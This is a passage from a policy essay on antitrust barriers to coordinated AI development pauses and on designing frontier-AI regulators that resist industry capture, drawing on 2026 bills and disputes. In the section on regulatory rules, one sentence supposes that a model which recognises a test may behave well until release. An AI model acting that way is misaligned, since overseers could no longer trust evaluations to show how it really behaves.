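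The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not deny that bad engineering is dangerous, but pointed out that cars, medicines and aircraft parts can be too, so an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Act. Congress had decided that competition is good for the public when it passed the Act, and a court could not reconsider that decision one industry at a time.

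The usual argument for a joint pause has the same form, since it holds that competition makes developers careless. Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have no dealings with them. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is largely one of scale. A judge could reasonably leave a danger of that size to Congress.

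Developers would do better to argue that cooperation improves what they sell. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the process keeps out members who want to suppress a rival product. In that case, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. A joint standard for testing whether models can hack would fit the Court's description much better than a shared limit on the pace of development.

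### Four ways to arrange a pause

The most detailed plan for a joint pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in a 2023 paper that Felstead analyses. Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models. Once notified, other developers stop work on similar models too. The developers investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume only once the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, which carry very different legal risks.

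In a voluntary pause, each company decides for itself under public pressure, without promising anything. The antitrust risk is low, because section 1 requires an agreement and courts don't infer one merely from rivals behaving alike. But in practice, public pressure may not give a company the 75 percent confidence in its rival that made caution the better choice in the payoff table.

In a pausing agreement, companies contract with one another to hire outside testers, notify the others if a model fails, and pause certain work until it is safe to resume. Felstead thinks there is a considerable risk that courts would condemn such an agreement per se, because the parties openly agree to restrict the development and supply of their models.

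The companies could avoid a contract with one another by each signing with a mutual auditor, which would test every developer's models and tell all of them when to stop. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave it no discretion. But one company's failed test would still halt another company's work, and a company would be unlikely to accept that unless it expected its rivals to accept the same terms. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy from a similar arrangement, in which a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors, each of which knew that the others had received them.

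An auditor's independence may also be hard to establish. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative that is hostile to the pacing plan, says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The other members of a scheme, and a court, would have reason to doubt the decisions of an auditor that depends on one member for that much money.

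Finally, a law or regulation could require the pause. Companies that stop work to comply are not conspiring, so section 1 would not prohibit the pause.

### The evidence a working pause leaves behind

Felstead's central point is that the features that would make a pause effective are the ones that would prove an illegal agreement.

| Feature | Why a pause needs it | How a plaintiff could use it |
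|---|---|---|
| **Firm commitment** | Each company knows what the others will do | Direct proof of an agreement |
| **Stated triggers and end conditions** | Nobody can quietly reinterpret the deal | Shows what the companies restricted, and for how long |
| **Notice of failed tests** | Rivals know when to stop | Shows competitors discussing unreleased products |
| **Verification** | Each company can trust the others | Shows rivals policing one another, as cartels do |
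| **Penalties for cheating** | Cheating stops paying | Shows that each company gave up its freedom to decide |

Any evidence that made a company trust its rival enough to be careful would probably also persuade a jury that the two had a deal. If the companies' lawyers removed that evidence to make the pause legally safer, each company would again have to guess whether the other was being careful.

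Verification can partly avoid this problem if companies don't also promise to pause. Evaluators inside each company could publish what it did last quarter, including which safety tests it ran and when it stopped training. Each company would then know much more about its rivals and could decide what to do next without promising anything. The reports would have to cover past conduct and be open to everyone, because private exchanges about future plans could themselves be evidence of collusion. This is close to the first step of Amodei's plan, though it would not hold back a company that gains more by cheating.

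Verification also has technical limits. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a commentary in The New Indian Express, notes that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes, so evaluators would have to be inside the building.

### Did the companies already agree?

To win their lawsuit, the subscribers must show that the companies made an agreement. They rely on the posts of 12 September and on a statement signed in July, in which senior staff at several developers acknowledged the pressure not to slow down alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone isn't enough.

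The lawsuit looks weak on the public record. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which would not by itself slow development. Musk doubted that research would slow. Competitors are generally protected when they ask the government for rules together, and the July statement was largely such a request. OpenAI wrote in November that it had paused without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards, though the lawsuit gives it a strong incentive to emphasise that.

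OpenAI has said it is working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body. The subscribers' best chance may be to obtain messages from those talks if their lawsuit goes ahead, which would show whether anyone discussed training schedules. They would also have to prove a loss, which means estimating how good an unbuilt model would have been.

An invitation to collude can lead to FTC action even if nobody accepts it. In 2010 the FTC acted against the truck-rental company U-Haul for urging a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks on a call with investors. The agency relied on the ban on unfair methods of competition, which private plaintiffs can't enforce. A similar case over Amodei's essay would be weak because he openly asked for government approval of the coordination he proposed.

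### Routes short of a full exemption

An antitrust exemption is a statute that removes specified conduct from antitrust liability. Enforcers can't create one, but they can advise on a particular plan or publish a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they say they will not challenge companies.

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a review letter stating whether the department would challenge it. The department can say that it doesn't intend to, decline to say, or warn that it might. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that answers often take months, which is too slow when researchers find a flaw that affects several companies' models. But enforcers can work faster. During the 2020 pandemic, they promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A six-month pause is also easier to plan ahead than sharing a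 newly found flaw. A letter doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit.

**New collaboration guidelines.** From 2000 until December 2024, the two federal agencies had joint guidelines on cooperation between competitors. These included a safety zone for companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less, and another for joint research if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for it. A pause among the leading developers would probably fit neither. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) therefore proposes new guidelines that specify when a safety agreement would be judged under the rule of reason. The agencies have opened an inquiry into replacing the old guidelines, and several groups have asked for a section on AI. Chairman Ferguson distrusts an exemption,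 but he may be open to guidance, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines (Felstead, 2026).

In April 2014 the same agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covered technical details such as the signatures of malicious software, not prices, output or business plans. A similar statement could cover model vulnerabilities, attempted misuse and safety incidents. It would help little with release dates or training speed, which are the kind of information the 2014 statement left out. Some companies remained uneasy, and in 2015 Congress passed an antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information.

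**The research joint venture statute.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research that companies carry out under a contract. Companies that notify the agencies also owe only actual damages, not triple, so the subscribers in the example above could collect $60 million instead of $180 million. The statute would probably cover joint work on tests for dangerous capabilities, but probably not a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a member's products. Felstead suggests an amendment to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

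The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026, would give companies a limited antitrust exemption when they share information or coordinate delays to deal with listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a substantial loss of human ability to oversee or disable AI. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only for that purpose, and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that was likely to increase the danger. Just Security's article makes a strong case for the bill, but its authors helped develop the proposal behind it. The bill had not become law by early December, and it will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

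The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence if they join a voluntary agreement that the government sets up and supervises to meet a threat to national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. A president could try to do the same for AI without waiting for Congress, but Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as hoaxes. Informal encouragement would not give companies the same protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from antitrust law just because officials had known about their price-fixing scheme and tolerated it.

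Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, since developers that paused would then be obeying Congress. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A statute would remove the antitrust problem but give companies a new reason to lobby, because whoever influenced the threshold for a pause would influence which developers had to stop.

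None of these American measures would protect an agreement in Europe. EU competition law allows some restrictive agreements if they bring technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, go no further than necessary and leave substantial competition in place. Britain's competition regulator went further for climate agreements in 2023, with guidance that lets companies defend them by counting the benefits to all British consumers, not just their own customers. The same reasoning could apply to an AI pause that might prevent a catastrophe, although the guidance doesn't cover AI.

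### Does uncertainty keep companies apart?

A clearer rule could help even if safety cooperation is already legal. Felstead expects most of it would survive a lawsuit, but thinks a company's lawyers may still advise against it for fear of years of litigation. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, gave Congress an example. Chinese developers have copied the abilities of American models by training on their answers, a technique called distillation. Meserole testified that antitrust worries made the forum's members cautious even in discussing how to detect this, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

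That evidence is useful, but it comes from an industry body that would benefit from looser rules. Just Security also accepts that competitive pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models despite the uncertainty. If a developer published a request for a review letter and the department refused to clear a carefully limited safety plan, that would be much stronger evidence that the law is the obstacle.

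Just Security gives a better example of when advice might not be enough. Under the government's voluntary framework, officials would review new models for 30 days before release. Suppose several developers would rather give officials 90 days, but none will wait the extra 60 while its rivals launch. Agreeing to wait might help the public, but it would be an agreement among competitors to delay their products.

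Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, says that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Khan similarly argues that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. These arguments are persuasive for joint testing and shared warnings, but less so for a race in which a company would be careful only if it knew its rivals were. Product law also does little about a model that causes harm before anyone sells it.

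The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One respondent noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another warned that *Professional Engineers* may bar courts from weighing safety against competition at all, which is a reason to doubt that guidance alone could protect a pause. The Chamber published no count of the answers, and one of its two options combined an exemption with guidance, although many respondents wanted only guidance.

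Others distrust the request itself, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson's "moat-digging" remark is a version of the entry-barrier theory of capture, and it applies best to the combination he named. An exemption alone would let the leading companies stop while everyone outside the deal caught up, so it would do little to keep rivals out. Regulation that also bound smaller developers could turn the pause into a barrier, particularly if the leaders wrote the safety tests to suit their own systems.

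Even without any regulation, the leading companies could still profit from an exemption, because a joint pause would cut all their training costs at once. An agreement made for that reason would probably have vague triggers and no end date. One made for safety should specify the dangerous capability and the conditions for resuming work, and leave each company free to keep spending on safeguards. The July bill would require companies to notify the Justice Department, so the department would see those terms before the pause began.

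## Can a regulator be designed to resist capture?

Any law that requires testing of frontier AI or slows its development needs an agency to apply it, and the companies will lobby that agency from the start. Legislators have tried many ways to protect older regulators from this pressure. Most of the evidence on what works comes from banking, medicines and energy, and it usually covers one design choice at a time.

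### Money and staff

Congress can fund a regulator from taxes or by charging the companies it oversees. Taxes leave the agency dependent on legislators whom the industry lobbies, but fees can be worse. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the American savings institutions it oversaw, which could switch to a different regulator. One of them, Washington Mutual, supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form so that the office would supervise it. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later.

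If five frontier developers shared an AI regulator's costs equally, each would pay 20 percent, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid of its regulator's budget. The AI regulator could still resist capture if developers couldn't switch to a different one. Nuclear operators, for example, pay most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget but can't take their reactors to another agency.

Fees can also come with conditions. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products, and in return the agency aims to finish most reviews by set deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. This is evidence against tight deadlines rather than against fees.

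A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a new model, with a possible 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The deadline stops officials from stalling, but a company could benefit from keeping the agency short of reviewers.

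Qualified reviewers are hard to find outside the industry. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. An agency could compete for them by paying more. Two hundred evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, which is about what the nuclear industry's inspection institute costs and 0.5 percent of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in sales. But Congress would have to accept paying each evaluator about twice what a cabinet secretary earns.

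Well-paid staff may still want a job in industry later, and the evidence on how this affects their work is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for firms that defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers. A possible explanation is that lawyers impress future employers by winning difficult cases, while examiners don't impress them by being strict. If so, an AI regulator should publish evaluators' findings under their names, so that catching a flaw the developer missed helps their careers.

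### Rules, discretion and overlapping agencies

A regulator with wide discretion can favour a company in every decision. A company has to influence a fixed rule only once, when officials write it, but the rule can also be wrong. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, supervisors let insolvent institutions stay open. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring them to act whenever a bank's capital fell below set levels. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that this rule had not prevented heavy losses in the financial crisis, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after the bank is in trouble. An AI rule tied to test scores could fail the same way, since a model that recognises a test may behave well until release. Fixed triggers would work better as a minimum, with officials free to act sooner.

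Several agencies can check one another if companies can't choose among them. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues studied American banks that federal and state supervisors took turns examining, on a schedule the banks did not control. Both applied the same rules, but the federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often. For AI, this is a reason to let state attorneys general act when a federal agency doesn't. Congress could also give powers to more than one federal department. The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department. The drawback of having several regulators is that companies might face conflicting orders.

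Where Congress puts the regulator also matters. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore drilling while regulating its safety, and the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon spill. The three main AI bills would each put their regulator inside the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business and has been approving Nvidia's chip sales to China. The president can also dismiss the commerce secretary at any time.

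### Giving the public a hearing

Most American states pay for an office that represents consumers when electricity companies want to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators in states with such an office tended to allow utilities lower profits. Politics may explain some of that difference, since states with consumer-minded voters are more likely to create the office. An equivalent for AI would need the right to appeal, as well as its own experts and access to confidential test results, without which it could only repeat what companies had published. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed AI charter authority would have a council of state attorneys general, but only as advisers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

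Publishing records of a regulator's meetings shows who is trying to influence it but doesn't make that influence more balanced. After the 2008 crisis, federal agencies logged their meetings on the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading with their own money. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec found that about 93 percent of those meetings were with financial companies, their trade groups or their lawyers. The Federal Communications Commission goes further in many of its proceedings, requiring visitors to file a summary of what they argued, usually within two business days. If an AI regulator had this rule, researchers could compare what each visitor requested with the regulator's next draft. That evidence is missing from the dispute over Europe's code of practice.

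Courts can force an agency to do its job if the statute is specific enough. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters, and the Environmental Protection Agency if it neglects a mandatory duty. But the Supreme Court held in 1985 that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law unless Congress has given them a standard to apply. A citizen could therefore enforce "the agency shall evaluate every covered model within 60 days" more easily than "the agency may evaluate". Companies, which have more lawyers, can also use the courts.

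### Three bills and a company's draft

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill in July, and she published a revised outline on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table also includes the bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October.

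| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can block a model** | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by refusing approval | Commerce secretary | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| **On what proof** | Catastrophic risk | Developer must win approval before release | Model fails federal standards or seems unacceptably dangerous | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes |
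| **Who evaluates** | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the company | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce |
| **State laws** | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Some overridden |

The second row matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose evaluators see a 30 percent chance that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The MONITOR Act would require the developer to resolve the doubt before release, while Anthropic's draft would let the model stay on sale unless the government persuaded a judge otherwise. Both would treat an obviously safe model the same way, but many cases may be doubtful because there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

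The SAFE AI Act gives officials the most power. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of its research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

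Government evaluators who work inside a company would see far more than outsiders do, and the company couldn't replace them for being strict. They could still become too friendly with their hosts. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant, and an AI regulator could do the same. The SAFE AI Act would also give companies time to lobby over the standards, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost at once.

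The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its July text defines catastrophic risk by the same casualty and damage figures as California's law (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The treatment of state laws has changed the most. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but argued that its sweeping preemption of state laws made it worse than nothing. The July bill narrowed that preemption, and Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws stand. Lawmakers still hadn't agreed on preemption by 4 December, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

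Washington can also stop a state law without preempting it. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### What Anthropic asked for

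Anthropic's draft bill would have required large developers, including Anthropic, to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Evaluators would have had 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger. But the government could have acted only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped control. No other federal agency could have suspended a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

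A month before the leak, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute had sent senators its minimum demands in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The draft provided for regular outside reviews, but it overrode some state laws and let companies decide much of what went into their safety plans. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that evaluators would need no licence. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

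That reply did not address the need for a court order. According to Common Dreams, Amodei published an outline on 30 November that went further, proposing independent testing and government authority to block models judged unsafe. It was an outline rather than a bill, so it did not specify how much proof the government would need.

The leaked draft shows what the company wanted, which is usually the hardest part of a capture case to document. It doesn't show capture, because the company didn't get the policy it wanted. By December every major bill had stronger blocking powers and kept stronger state laws. There is also a legitimate reason to want a judge involved, as Anthropic's own experience that year had shown.

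### Licensing

Licensing gives the government a veto, because companies must earn a licence. The idea was once popular with the industry, and in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS. That year, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal published a Senate framework that proposed an independent oversight body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. It would have required risk management and testing before release as conditions of a licence, and included the possibility of letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too.

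Critics fear that licences shield the companies that already have them, but the history of American aviation suggests that this depends on what the licence is for. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided whether the public needed another airline on a route, kept new trunk airlines out for 40 years. In 1978 Congress ended the board's control over entry but kept safety certification by the Federal Aviation Administration, and new airlines soon started flying. An AI licence should therefore depend only on safety, with no limit on the number of licences and no right for competitors to object.

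A safety licence still costs money, and fixed costs weigh most on small companies, as in the $10 million audit example. Proposals usually exempt them. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million from other users in the previous year.

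Exemptions based on size protect small competitors, but they also exempt small developers with dangerous models, which become easier to build every year. In 2025, Ball estimated that AI algorithms were becoming about 400 percent more efficient each year, a fivefold improvement. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train this year would take 2 × 10²⁶ next year and 4 × 10²⁵ the year after. It would then fall below the 10²⁶ threshold used in state law and the FRONTIER Act, though it would be just as dangerous. Ball would rather regulate companies than models because companies change more slowly. That approach helps with model updates and internal research, but it doesn't solve the problem of small newcomers.

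Jayapal's charter plan shows how licensing can increase the incentive to lobby. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, while the authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need reapproval every ten years. Each large developer would have a reason to court legislators, who could reward friends and punish critics one company at a time. The plan's ban on owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure would reduce the companies' power, but Congress would still decide which large developers could operate.

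### Private certifiers

Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers, instead of creating a central regulator. Joining would be optional. A developer that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. If a customer used a certified developer's model to run a fraud, for example, the victims generally couldn't sue the developer. Certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so the government could discover what works. They could also pass safety information between developers who might fear antitrust trouble if they exchanged it directly.

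The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea by relying on independent verification organisations. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, one of Ball's employers, praised the bill for creating "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Fathom has promoted this model, so its approval is unsurprising.

Developers would choose among the certifiers, which creates another risk of capture. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took market share from Standard & Poor's and Moody's, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. Competition gave issuers the high ratings they wanted. Ball expects this danger and includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom", with government overseeing the certifiers.

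Those safeguards depend on the government being willing to shut down a bad certifier, which is difficult when there are few. Suppose three certifiers serve five developers. A certifier with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left, and closing it would leave both clients with only two certifiers to choose from. In 2005, three years after the collapse of Arthur Andersen, American prosecutors agreed not to take the audit firm KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters. Many observers thought they feared reducing the number of big audit firms from four to three.

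Assigning certifiers to developers at random would remove the incentive to please clients, as it did for pollution auditors in Gujarat, but it would also remove most of the competition that Ball wants. Alternatively, the government could do the testing itself. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that, with roughly five frontier developers, this could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. But it warns that any requirement to pass tests before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to run them.

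### Officials who reward and punish

A regulator that companies can't influence may still serve the politicians who control it. The 2026 dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic showed how far officials could go even without an AI regulator.

Anthropic held one of the Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created that label mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. It can bar military contractors from using a product in their work for the department, so the penalty would reach well beyond Anthropic's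 own contract. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of Hegseth's statement.

Elected officials are responsible for the armed forces, and a supplier that can veto lawful operations is a real risk in wartime. That gave the government a good reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't explain why the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply the models. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

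Anthropic sued, and the courts restrained the government slowly and only in part. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public stance. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different statute while it considered the case.

Dickinson lists biased enforcement among the dangers of laws written for one technology, and would rely on general law instead. The Pentagon dispute weakens that argument, because officials used general procurement powers. But a licensing office would give them a less conspicuous way to punish a company. If reviews could last up to 60 days, an official could approve a donor's model in 10 days and a critic's in 50 without missing a deadline. That 40-day difference is close to the six weeks by which Anthropic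 delayed its next model.

Informal approval is even harder to challenge. Trump's order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, but that summer OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this amounts to government approval of model releases. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal against. A licensing law with written criteria, reasons for each decision and public review times would give officials less room for favouritism than they have now.

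An emergency power needs a different protection, because a hearing before every order could leave a dangerous model running for months. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately when it finds an emergency. The airline can ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review that finding, and the board has five days to rule on it and 60 days to decide the whole appeal. If Congress gave a court the same deadlines, the Commerce Department could stop a model first and defend its decision within the week. The judge would need technical evidence from someone other than the developer. Under the SAFE AI Act, the obvious witnesses would be the government's evaluators inside the company, who would work for the department that issued the order.
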